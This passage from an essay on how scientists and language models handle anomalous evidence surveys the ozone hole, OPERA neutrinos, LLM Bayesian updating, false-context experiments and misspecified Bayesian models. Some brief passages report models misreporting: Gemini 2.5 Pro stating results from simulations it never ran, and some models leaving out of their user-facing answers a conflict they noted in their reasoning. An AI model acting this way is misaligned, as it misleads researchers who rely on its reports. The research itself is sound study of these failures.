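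The satellite's ozone mapper made about 50 million measurements a year. The software flagged any below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, as possible errors, but kept the data. The threshold was reasonable because nobody had reliably recorded such a low value before 1983. In mid-1984 the team processed the readings from October 1983 and saw a sudden increase in flags. They suspected the instrument, which was well past its design lifetime of one year, and compared its readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole. Correct ground measurements would have confirmed the low values, but the station's operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths and reported about 300 units, a normal value.

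*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) says that correct data from the South Pole arrived in October 1984 and agreed with the satellite data. The NASA team submitted a conference abstract that December. Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their own discovery in May 1985, three months before the conference. Bhartia and McPeters were on the NASA team and have an interest in correcting the story, but an abstract from 1984 is hard to reconcile with the claim that NASA found the low values only after reading Farman's paper.

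The legend is partly true, because expectations had shaped the data processing. The software converted measured light into ozone amounts using 21 standard ozone profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 units. It couldn't reliably calculate a value far below that range, and the team had to extend the profiles before they could map the hole. They also had little theoretical reason to expect a hole, since models predicted a global decline of about 1% per decade. Even so, suspicion of the instrument seems to have delayed the result by a few months. Deleting the flagged readings would have done far more harm. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes that automated laboratories keep a register of unexplained anomalies for this reason.

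### Faster-than-light neutrinos

In September 2011, physicists working on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent 730 km from CERN to a detector in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. If correct, this would have contradicted special relativity. A second run in November gave the same result. Science News' *Loose cable blamed for speedy neutrinos* quotes a Nobel laureate who said it had always been clear to him that the result could not be true.

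In February 2012 the collaboration found a loose fibre-optic cable between a GPS receiver and a computer card. UPI (2012) reported that tightening it changed the signal's travel time by 60 nanoseconds. The November run had used the same timing equipment, so it would have reproduced the error. The experiment recorded 15,223 neutrino events over three years, but they all relied on the same clock, so their number gave no protection against a fault in it.

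The cable was not immediately confirmed as the cause. Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012) reproduces an announcement that describes two possible faults and says both needed further tests. Correcting one of them would have made the neutrinos' measured speed even higher. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, then timed neutrinos from the same beam with a different detector and found no early arrival. The OPERA collaboration's corrected paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), also gives an arrival time consistent with the speed of light.

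When the OPERA physicists and the NASA team saw their anomalies, both suspected the equipment, kept the data and looked for an independent measurement. The equipment was at fault in only one of the two cases, and neither group could have known from its own readings alone whether its suspicion was right.

### How language models assign blame

No published experiment seems to have given language models a strange laboratory result and counted how often they call it an error. The nearest is *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents 26 research problems, each starting from real observations that challenge current understanding, and asked for a mechanism. The best agents' mechanisms predicted new data almost as well as those found by human scientists (47.4% against 48.8%) but supported far fewer scientific insights (42.4% at most, against 69.7%). However, the instructions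 present the observations as something to explain, so an agent has little reason to dismiss them. Agents also often failed to run experiments that would reduce their uncertainty, and an agent with that habit would probably be slow to check a suspect instrument.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to judging between explanations. In each of five cases, a fairly small open-weight model had to choose which of two rival accounts was the correct reinterpretation. One case asked whether dark energy or grey dust explained why distant supernovae looked unexpectedly faint. Another asked whether a material was a quasicrystal (a new kind of ordered solid) or ordinary crystals that had grown together. The model was right 87% of the time when it could recognise the episodes, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers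 disguised the names. Five cases and one small model are limited evidence, but the result suggests that a model can know about past anomalies without being able to judge a new one.

An agent can also keep a familiar law without blaming any instrument. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave an agent simulated data from worlds with slightly altered laws. In one world, drag increased with speed to the power 1.6. The agent's analysis gave a power of about 1.54, but it reported ordinary linear drag because that was simpler. In another, gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, and the agent recovered the altered law in four of five runs. One run rejected the familiar law because the orbit slowly rotated. The agent may have treated the two cases differently because linear drag still predicted new data well, while a rotating orbit is hard to dismiss as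 a small misfit. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, and only two of those used the familiar laws, so the study can't show that learned expectations caused the drag error. Models also make the opposite mistake. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 36.1% of reports on a world with normal physics claimed false anomalies or gave unsupported explanations.

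The clearest examples of models rejecting true evidence come from the news. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he showed it news articles and images, and the model replied that they were AI-generated and listed the "dead giveaways". It was offline at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date and apologised once it could look up current information.

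This resembles the problem of the single instrument, since all the evidence came from one person who might have been playing a trick. But that doesn't excuse the model. Its claim that the articles were fake depended on the auxiliary assumption that no time had passed since its training data ended. Companies release models months after that date and people keep using them after release, so this was the weakest assumption and the model should have dropped it first.

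In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, a WIRED journalist asked several chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that the user had been confused by sensational headlines or misinformation. WIRED's report, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, adds that the AI search company Perplexity had classified the question as "likely fraud" and passed it to a weaker model. That version of ChatGPT was trained on data up to September 2024, and WIRED called its answer expected behaviour. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* doubts that the cutoff is the real explanation. Claude's training data also predated the raid, but it searched the web and answered correctly.

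ChatGPT had seen no evidence of the raid except the question itself, so its mistake was to deny the event without checking. Gemini had the evidence in its context and rejected it. Both are anecdotes about models from 2025, and people share such failures because they are funny, so the anecdotes don't show how often these failures happen. Experiments can measure that by giving models documents that contradict what they learned in training.

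## How a language model weighs new evidence against what it learned

A model that rejects true news articles may have a very firm prior, or it may be bad at combining evidence with any prior. Researchers test the second possibility by giving a model data about something for which it has no prior, such as an invented protein, and comparing its updating with Bayes' rule. They test how firm a prior is by showing the model a document that contradicts a fact it learned in training. In these tests models usually give up learned facts too easily, and the wording of the request strongly affects how easily they do so.

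### Learning from context as Bayesian inference

A language model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its context and continue it. In 2021 Xie and colleagues proposed a reason in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Every document follows some underlying topic or format, which they called a concept, and to predict the next word well a model has to work out which one. The best prediction is an average over all the concepts:

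P(next word | context) = Σ P(next word | concept, context) × P(concept | context)

The last term is a posterior, so a model that learns to predict text well should behave as if it applied Bayes' rule. Its prior for each concept should reflect how common that concept was in its training text.

Suppose a model reads "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Turkey:". This could be a list of capitals or a list of largest cities. If the two kinds of list are equally common, the model should divide its probability between Ankara and Istanbul. If the list also contains "Canada: Ottawa", the model should give nearly all of the probability to Ankara, because Ottawa isn't Canada's largest city.

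On this account, the model infers what kind of text it is reading rather than what is true. A text that begins by claiming that London is the capital of Poland will probably keep treating London as the capital, since most texts are self-consistent. An ideal text predictor could answer "London" without giving the claim any credence, so experiments with false documents are hard to interpret.

### Coin flips

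Coins are a convenient test because the correct posterior is easy to calculate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked several small open models to predict a flip, using 50 different wordings. Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt made little difference to models without instruction training, which generally still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%. Giving the models examples of flips worked much better. Three examples improved the predictions considerably, though even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's bias.

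The researchers then switched coins halfway through a run, from one that landed heads 75% of the time to one that did so 25% of the time. A learner with an ordinary Beta prior never forgets a flip, so it adapts slowly. The models' predictions were closer to those of a learner that shrinks its old totals of heads and tails before adding each new flip:

a ← γa + 1 if heads, b ← γb + 1 if tails

Here the totals a and b both shrink at every flip, and γ is slightly below 1.

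This kind of forgetting quickly removes even a very rigid prior. After 100 flips with 80 heads, the Beta(5000, 5000) learner described earlier still estimated the probability of heads at 0.503. If it discounted its totals with γ = 0.9, the weight of its prior would fall from 10,000 flips to about a quarter of a flip, and its estimate would be about 0.79 if the heads were evenly spread. But it would never retain more than about ten flips' worth of evidence, so it could never become confident of a small effect. The value 0.9 is only an illustration, and Gupta and colleagues describe the models' discount as slight.

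One earlier study attributes most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating. Later tests are less favourable to the models' updating. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 100 coin flips one at a time. Their predicted probabilities usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5 and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. Other researchers have found that models weigh evidence partly by its position in the context, whereas a strict Bayesian would reach the same conclusion from independent observations in any order. An agent that weighs evidence this way might give a strange reading less weight just because it came early in a long laboratory record.

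### Updating from a stated prior

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested updating in a setting closer to research. In their ProteinWorld game, a model has to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. It receives a prior probability for each class and the exact distributions of experimental results for each class. In each of up to six rounds, it chooses an experiment, reads the result and states new probabilities. The researchers also had models play Twenty Questions about animals. They compared the models' answers with the correct posterior, and compared the models' final success with that of a program that calculated the exact posterior and used it to choose experiments.

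Five open models first had to state their probabilities without reasoning. They broke Bayes' rule in both games, and their final probability for the true answer was at least 30 percentage points below the program's. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

Three of the models could also reason before answering. In ProteinWorld, this brought them very close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program's success. They set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. A harder version of the game had no simple formula for the posterior, so a player had to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation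 and also matched the program.

Current models can therefore do the calculation. However, the study supplied the prior in ProteinWorld, and in Twenty Questions every candidate started out equally likely. The proteins were invented, so the models had no learned beliefs about them to overcome. The study is good evidence about updating, but it doesn't test how much learned beliefs weaken a model's response to evidence. A laboratory agent has to estimate for itself the prior odds that a new compound superconducts and the probability of a loose wire. If those estimates are bad, its answer will be bad even if it calculates perfectly.

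Those numbers may also change from one session to the next. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 90% and at least 95% on a review site. When they asked in separate conversations, almost every model broke almost every law of probability they tested in more than half of its sets of answers. When they asked in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent that works over many sessions would probably do better if it kept a written record of its probabilities.

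### Documents that contradict learned knowledge

To test learned beliefs, researchers show a model a false document that contradicts something it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) did this with five models and 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film. Each document was a single, confidently worded sentence with a wrong answer. The study estimated how often a fact had appeared in a model's training data from the monthly Wikipedia page views of the question's subject.

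In one condition the model saw the sentence and then the question. In another it first gave its own answer, and in the next message he told it that a new source contradicted that answer. For 100 of the questions, he also told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. "Obscure" and "famous" are the least and most viewed thirds of the subjects.

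| Model | Sentence alone: obscure | Sentence alone: famous | After own answer: obscure | After own answer: famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

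When the models saw only the false sentence, they nearly always followed it. They followed it less often after giving their own answer, especially about famous subjects, but most still switched to its answer most of the time. These figures partly reflect ignorance, because without any document the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly. But in a variant where the prompt restated the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence in 98.2% of the cases where that answer had been right, so ignorance can't explain all of it.

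Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by using only questions that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. This left 86 questions in psychology, economics and health. For each question, a language model wrote a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer. The models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, usually adopted the document's answer. Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict with what the model knew. Models were much more likely to keep the correct answer when they mentioned a conflict.

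For Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the conflict appeared considerably more often in the reasoning than in the explanation given to the user. Leaving it out is a serious fault in a scientific assistant, because a researcher who sees only the final answer won't know there is an anomaly to investigate.

### What decides which source wins

Plausibility strongly affects whether models resist a false document. Luo and colleagues also asked models to use the false documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. The models flagged almost all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. In the multiple-choice test, they were most resistant to documents with openly absurd claims, which came from an older benchmark.

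Earlier work also shows that models are more likely to follow a false document when it is coherent. In one study that Jeripity Venkata reviews, researchers replaced only a name in an existing passage, and models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time. In another, researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. The number of passages also matters. When models had 50 to 100 passages to draw on, they gave a memorised answer in under 3.6% of cases.

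This is roughly what a Bayesian would expect, since an implausible claim needs more evidence and many passages provide more evidence than one. It is also fairly good news for discovery, because a real anomaly is implausible by definition, so a model will probably at least flag it. That is all Thais and colleagues ask of scientific AI. Subtle anomalies are more worrying, because a model may accept the result without noticing that it contradicts anything.

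The effect of familiarity is less consistent. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Models were more likely to give the memorised capital for frequently mentioned countries, but this pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 and disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Those two may have been trained on so much text that they learned the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries well. For capitals, the average model gave the memorised answer only 30% of the time.

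*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that documents changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change often. A rational learner should do the opposite, needing little evidence to accept a new prime minister and a great deal to accept a new date of birth. Gemini's denial that the year was 2025 fits the reported pattern, since few facts change as predictably as the year. Jeripity Venkata found no separate effect of changeability, which he measured by how often editors had revised the subject's Wikidata entry. However, most of his questions concerned films and books, and editors can revise an entry without any change in the fact being tested.

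The wording of the request matters most. All five models followed the document essentially every time when Jeripity Venkata told them to use only that document, but GPT-5.5 followed the same sentences only 6% of the time when he told it to use its own knowledge. Since GPT-5.5 could give either answer on request, its usual compliance may reflect how it interprets the request rather than which answer it rates as more likely to be true. A laboratory agent may therefore report zero resistance when it has to state what the data show, but call the same reading an artefact when asked for its own assessment.

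Smaller changes in wording also matter. Fouilhé and colleagues found that phrasing alone, such as replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", could change a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more. Inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question made one model follow the claim 93% of the time, up from 29%. In other model families, the same paragraph often had the opposite effect.

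In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) expressed false claims in 19 ways and tested 18 models on them. The models were more easily persuaded by claims that cited an authority and less easily by claims such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London". This is sensible, because an authority is usually more reliable than somebody's brother. But the models were also more easily persuaded by commands to remember the claim and by language meant for small children, neither of which is evidence.

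A Bayesian learner's belief about Poland's capital shouldn't depend on a paragraph about plant cells, because the paragraph is equally probable whichever city is the capital (a likelihood ratio of 1). If such a paragraph can change the answer by 64 points, no single number describes how strongly the model holds the belief. A researcher who tests only one wording could conclude that the model resists new evidence or that it accepts evidence too easily, depending on the wording.

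These experiments may also exaggerate how often models resist new evidence. Augenstein's group compared artificial tests with real documents retrieved to check claims. The real documents rarely conflicted directly with what the models had learned, and the models rejected them less often than they rejected the artificial ones. None of these studies used real documents on scientific anomalies, which could give different results from both.

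### Components inside the model

Attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, appear to help settle conflicts between what a model learned in training and what its prompt says. Jeripity Venkata describes work that identified "memory heads", which mainly retrieve learned facts, and "context heads", which mainly bring in information from the prompt. In principle, weakening the memory heads could make a model give more weight to new evidence.

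This is probably too simple. Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work which found that heads could switch roles when the conflict changed slightly, and that the effect of altering several heads wasn't just the sum of their separate effects. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store many facts, also play a part. According to research that Jeripity Venkata summarises, models can ignore a document either because attention heads don't retain its content or because feed-forward layers overwrite it with learned knowledge.

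To see when the model decides, Fouilhé and colleagues also converted its internal state after each layer into word probabilities and compared those for the memorised answer and the answer in the prompt. In every model family, the two probabilities clearly diverged only in the second half of the network. This shows where the preference becomes visible, but not what determines it. Nobody has yet found a component that controls the strength of a prior.

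### When a model drops a strong prior

A model can also give too little weight to what it already believes. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe a system that looks for hypotheses whose test results change a language model's beliefs. In a later addition to the paper, they tested whether GPT-4o could combine its prior with new evidence unaided. GPT-4o initially gave the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a probability of 0.96. After they showed it 25 supporting facts and 25 contradicting ones, the probability fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior.

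Agarwal and colleagues' own method gave 0.74. They collect 30 yes-or-no answers from the model before it sees the evidence and 30 after, then pool them as if they were coin flips. For example, 30 yes answers before the evidence and 15 after it give (1 + 30 + 15)/62, or 0.74. They conclude that an explicit update is necessary because the model ignores its prior when given new evidence.

However, 0.74 isn't necessarily the right answer. If each contradicting fact is exactly as strong as a supporting one, the two sets cancel out, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 0.96. But suppose 80% of such facts would support the hypothesis if it were true, and only 50% if it were false. An even split then counts against the hypothesis by about 70,000 to 1, and the probability should fall almost to zero. The pooling formula gives 0.74 in both cases because it ignores how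 probable the facts would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

GPT-4o's 0.51 is still suspicious because it is so close to the share of supporting facts. The wording may be partly responsible. The system's standard prompt, listed by Agarwal and colleagues, asks for a judgement "based on the available evidence from prior experiments", which a model could reasonably interpret as an instruction to disregard its prior. The test also covers only one hypothesis and one model from 2024, but it does show that an explicit calculation can keep a model's prior in the result if the calculation uses sensible likelihoods.

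### Altered pictures of familiar things

Learned expectations influenced models' answers much more in tests with images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked models to count the stripes, legs or other parts. On average the models were right only about 17% of the time, and they usually gave the number for the normal object. Telling them to double-check helped very little.

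The fourth stripe may never have reached the part of the model that answers, even though the error looks like a prior overwhelming clear evidence. If the model's internal description of the picture omits the stripe, nothing in it contradicts the prior. The error would then come from how the model reads the picture, and weakening the prior would only make the model less certain. The danger for a laboratory is similar either way, since a model that reads graphs or microscope images could report the normal result without any sign of conflict. These models were from 2025, and later ones may count much better.

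### Training on surprising text

Developers can also put new evidence into a model's weights by training it further. Text has a larger effect in this training when the model's prior made it unlikely, whether or not the text is true. Training reduces −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. This pushes up that word's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.999 for a word with a probability of 0.001 but only 0.1 for a word with a probability of 0.9.

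Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, studied the side effects of training models on new information, using 1,320 short texts, many of them bizarre. One described vermilion as the colour most associated with joy. A model trained on that text also began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The researchers measured this spillover as the factor by which training raised the word's probability in unrelated sentences on the same theme.

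The best predictor of spillover was how surprising the key word had been beforehand. Spillover was high when the model had given the word a probability below about one in a thousand, and very low above that. The pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text, even with other training in between. It was much weaker when the model simply read the text in its context window. The models were fairly small by current standards, and the researchers don't know the mechanism. Spillover grew with memorisation of the text in one model family but not in the other two.

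A model trained on the laboratory's report of the superconducting compound could start to predict zero resistance in unrelated materials. Sun and colleagues found two ways to limit this kind of spillover. One is to rewrite the text so that it leads up to the surprising word through intermediate ideas, which reduced spillover by a median of 50 to 75%, depending on the model. The other is to discard the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. In one model this reduced spillover by a median of 96%, and the model still learned the text. The first method suggests that a model can learn a surprising result with less spillover if the text also explains it.

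### Whether "near-dogmatic" is the right description

In most of these results, a single sentence was often enough to override what the model had learned. Suppose a model gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*. A sentence naming someone else would need a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to bring those odds to even, and few unsourced sentences are that reliable. Yet GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted such sentences about 70% of the time for the most famous subjects, even after giving their own answers. If those answers express beliefs, the models change them too easily.

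The image tests and Gemini's denial of the date come closest to the description. In both, the model kept its expectation despite evidence that should have been decisive. But the image result may be a failure of perception, and Gemini's prior was not near-dogmatic for an agent with web access.

The weight a model gives to its learned knowledge is unstable. This could harm a laboratory as much as a near-dogmatic prior, because the model could treat the same reading as a discovery under one prompt and as the result of a loose wire under another. But instability is easier to fix, because developers can test several wordings, require the model to report conflicts, and have it calculate explicitly from stated priors and likelihoods.

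However, models may treat laws of nature differently from facts about film directors and capital cities. Thousands of other learned facts depend on the conservation of energy, far more than depend on who directed a film. A direct test would measure how firmly a model holds an established scientific principle, then add independent results of known strength and check whether its odds change as fast as Bayes' rule requires. None of these experiments did that, so a model might still hold to the conservation of energy after a hundred good measurements against it, even if one sentence is enough to change its answer about who directed a film.

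## When the true explanation is not among the hypotheses

If the true explanation is among the learner's hypotheses, giving it a very small prior only delays learning. Suppose instead that a learner considers just two explanations for the zero-resistance reading, a loose wire and a contaminated sample, when the compound really is a superconductor. Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability between the two faults. As readings accumulate, the learner will usually become almost certain of one of them, though both are wrong.

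### The closest wrong hypothesis

The hypothesis that wins is normally the one whose predictions are closest to the real data. Statisticians measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the true probability of an observation x, and Q(x) is the probability that a hypothesis gives it, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible observations. This is the average amount by which one observation raises the log odds of the truth over the hypothesis. It is zero only if the hypothesis gets every probability right, and infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that can happen. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

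A learner whose only two hypotheses, Q1 and Q2, are both wrong can compare them with each other but not with the true distribution, P. On average, each observation adds D(P‖Q2) − D(P‖Q1) to the log odds of Q1 over Q2, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis closer to P.

Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a learner who considers only the possibilities 50% and 90%. The divergences are

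50%: 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020 nats

90%: 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.311 nats

If the learner starts with even odds, the expected log odds after 100 flips are 100 × 0.291 = 29.1, which corresponds to odds of about 4 × 10¹² to 1 in favour of a fair coin. After 1,000 flips with 600 heads, the odds are about 10¹²⁶ to 1.

Yet the coin is clearly not fair. A fair coin gives an average of 500 heads in 1,000 flips, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 heads is 6.3 standard deviations too many, which would pass the particle physicists' test for a discovery. The learner is so confident that the coin is fair only because the 90% hypothesis fits even worse, at almost 32 standard deviations from the result. Bayes' rule uses the ratio of the two likelihoods, which can be the same whether both hypotheses fit well or both fit terribly. To find out whether either fits,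 the learner needs a separate check that compares the data with what each hypothesis predicts.

Divergence is also an average over all the data, so a rare anomaly may hardly affect it. Suppose a strange reading occurs once in 10,000 measurements. Theory A gives it a probability of 10⁻⁸, while theory B gives it the correct 10⁻⁴. Each strange reading then favours B by 10,000 to 1, but this adds only 10⁻⁴ × log(10⁴), or about 0.0009 nats per measurement, to B's advantage. If A predicts the ordinary readings better by just 0.001 nats per measurement, A has the lower divergence, and the learner's probability for B will approach zero. A laboratory that pools all its data to compare theories could overlook an anomaly this way even if no one dismissed it as an error.

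### What the theorems guarantee

Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior is eventually confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If there is more than one such hypothesis, the posterior need not converge.

For example, suppose a learner watching flips of a fair coin considers only two chances of heads, 40% and 60%, which are equally close to the truth. Each head multiplies the odds of 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the log odds wander at random. After 10,000 flips, an excess of 100 heads over tails is ordinary, and it produces odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of 60%. Later the learner may be just as certain of 40%. If the list included the truth, such certainty should almost never reverse, so repeated reversals are a good sign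 that the truth is missing.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters and worked out how fast the posterior gathers around the closest hypothesis. Their theorem assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the closest hypothesis is a finite divergence from the truth. It also assumes that the prior puts enough probability near that hypothesis and that the set of hypotheses is not too complex for the amount of data.

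Misspecification is sometimes harmless under these conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve can find the right curve even if it wrongly assumes that the measurement errors follow a normal distribution. But its stated uncertainty may still be wrong. Jewson explains that when the model is wrong, an interval to which the learner assigns 95% probability need not contain even the closest value in 95% of repeated experiments.

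An agent that chooses its own experiments has a further problem, because the closest hypothesis depends on what it measures, and it chooses what to measure using the hypothesis it currently favours. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that the actions of such learners in economics sometimes never settle. A laboratory agent might likewise alternate between two wrong theories, with each leading it to run experiments whose results favour the other.

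### When the posterior misses the best hypothesis

In 2004, Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that a learner whose list of hypotheses omits the true explanation can fail to find even the best one on the list, however much data it has.

In their construction, a learner predicts yes-or-no labels using an infinite list of rules. Suppose one good rule is wrong 20% of the time, and every other rule is wrong 35% of the time. The bad rules are always right on the easy 30% of examples and give random answers on the rest. After m examples, the chance that a particular bad rule has been right every time is only 2^(−0.7m). But because the list is infinite, it always contains a bad rule with a perfect record on those m examples.

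Whether the lucky rule overtakes the good one depends on the prior. If the prior falls slowly down the list, roughly as 1/k for the rule in position k, the lucky rule's prior is typically about 2^(−0.7m). The good rule may have a large prior, but it has made mistakes, so it gives the observed labels a probability of only about 2^(−0.72m). With enough examples, the lucky rule therefore overtakes it. Once that rule starts making mistakes, another lucky rule replaces it, and the learner keeps being wrong about 35% of the time. This happens even if the learner started out 99% sure of the good rule.

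Blackwell and Dubins's theorem would rule out this failure if the good rule, with random errors added, correctly described how the labels arise, but in this construction it doesn't. The failure also requires a very rich set of rules. Grünwald and Langford point out that a finite list is safe. An AI system that can generate explanations indefinitely is closer to the dangerous case, because some of them will fit the existing data by luck. A slowly falling prior, which protects a learner against surprises in simpler problems, contributes to the failure here.

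The example is artificial, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in ordinary curve fitting. They simulated data in which the right curve was a flat line at zero. About half the points were scattered around the line with normal errors, and the rest lay exactly on it, at a single position. The learner considered polynomials of increasing complexity and assumed errors were equally large everywhere.

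As the number of points increased, the learner moved its probability from the flat line to increasingly complex curves, and it predicted poorly. The same method worked very well when the points lying exactly on the line were removed, even though those points look like ideal evidence for the line.

The learner went wrong because no single hypothesis can describe errors that are zero in one place and large elsewhere, but a blend of many wiggly curves can partly imitate them. The blend gives the observed data a higher probability than the flat line does, so Bayes' rule favours it, even though it is worse at predicting the average value at each position. Grünwald and van Ommen fixed this by giving the data less weight relative to the prior. They say it remains to be seen how often such failures occur with real data.

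### Leaving room for something else

The obvious remedy is to add "something else" to the list of hypotheses. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. It is true if all the others are false, so the list is complete by definition. Abner Shimony developed the idea in 1970 as part of an account in which scientists compare only theories that someone has seriously proposed but remain open to others.

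In John Earman's later account, a new theory is "shaven off" from the catch-all, taking some of its probability while the older theories keep theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which becomes an explicit possible cause of symptoms that doctors would previously have put under "something else". Earman was dissatisfied with his account because, if each new theory takes its share from the same reserve, later theories have to start with less and less probability. He also doubted that the account could describe a scientific revolution.

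How large should the reserve be? In an exchange with Barnard reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician Leonard Savage said that adding "something else" to the hypotheses is quite workable if one can honestly believe that it is rather improbable. The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason to doubt that scientists can honestly believe this about fundamental theories. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their time supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. If he is right, today's scientists are probably missing some of these "unconceived alternatives" too.

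A probability for the catch-all is not enough to apply Bayes' rule. The learner also needs to know how probable the evidence is if the catch-all is true, and "something else" makes no predictions. Shimony thought that one shouldn't even give it a numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turn this into a formal system that they call open-minded Bayesianism. In one version, the learner writes the catch-all's prior as an unknown τ and its probability for the evidence E as an unknown x(E). The posterior of an explicit hypothesis H is then

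P(H | E) = (1 − τ) P(H) P(E | H) / [(1 − τ) Σ P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) + τ x(E)]

where the priors on the right assume that one of the explicit hypotheses is true. Nobody can calculate this number. But the denominator is the same for every explicit hypothesis, so the learner can still calculate the odds between any two of them. In the other version, the learner leaves out the catch-all and states every probability on the assumption that the truth is on the current list.

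In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ for the careful kitchen and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the careless one, so if she started with even odds, she should now favour carelessness by 3.2 million to 1. But the result was very improbable under both hypotheses, and it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would have made five positives certain.

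Standard Bayesianism gives her no way to assess this idea, because it wasn't on her list. Wenmackers and Romeijn let her add it, choose the prior it would have had, and then apply the old evidence. Even if she sets that prior at a hundredth of the careless kitchen's, the five results favour contamination over the careless kitchen by 3,125 to 1, so contamination ends up ahead by about 31 to 1. The odds of 3.2 million to 1 between the careless and careful kitchens are still correct, but both hypotheses are probably irrelevant.

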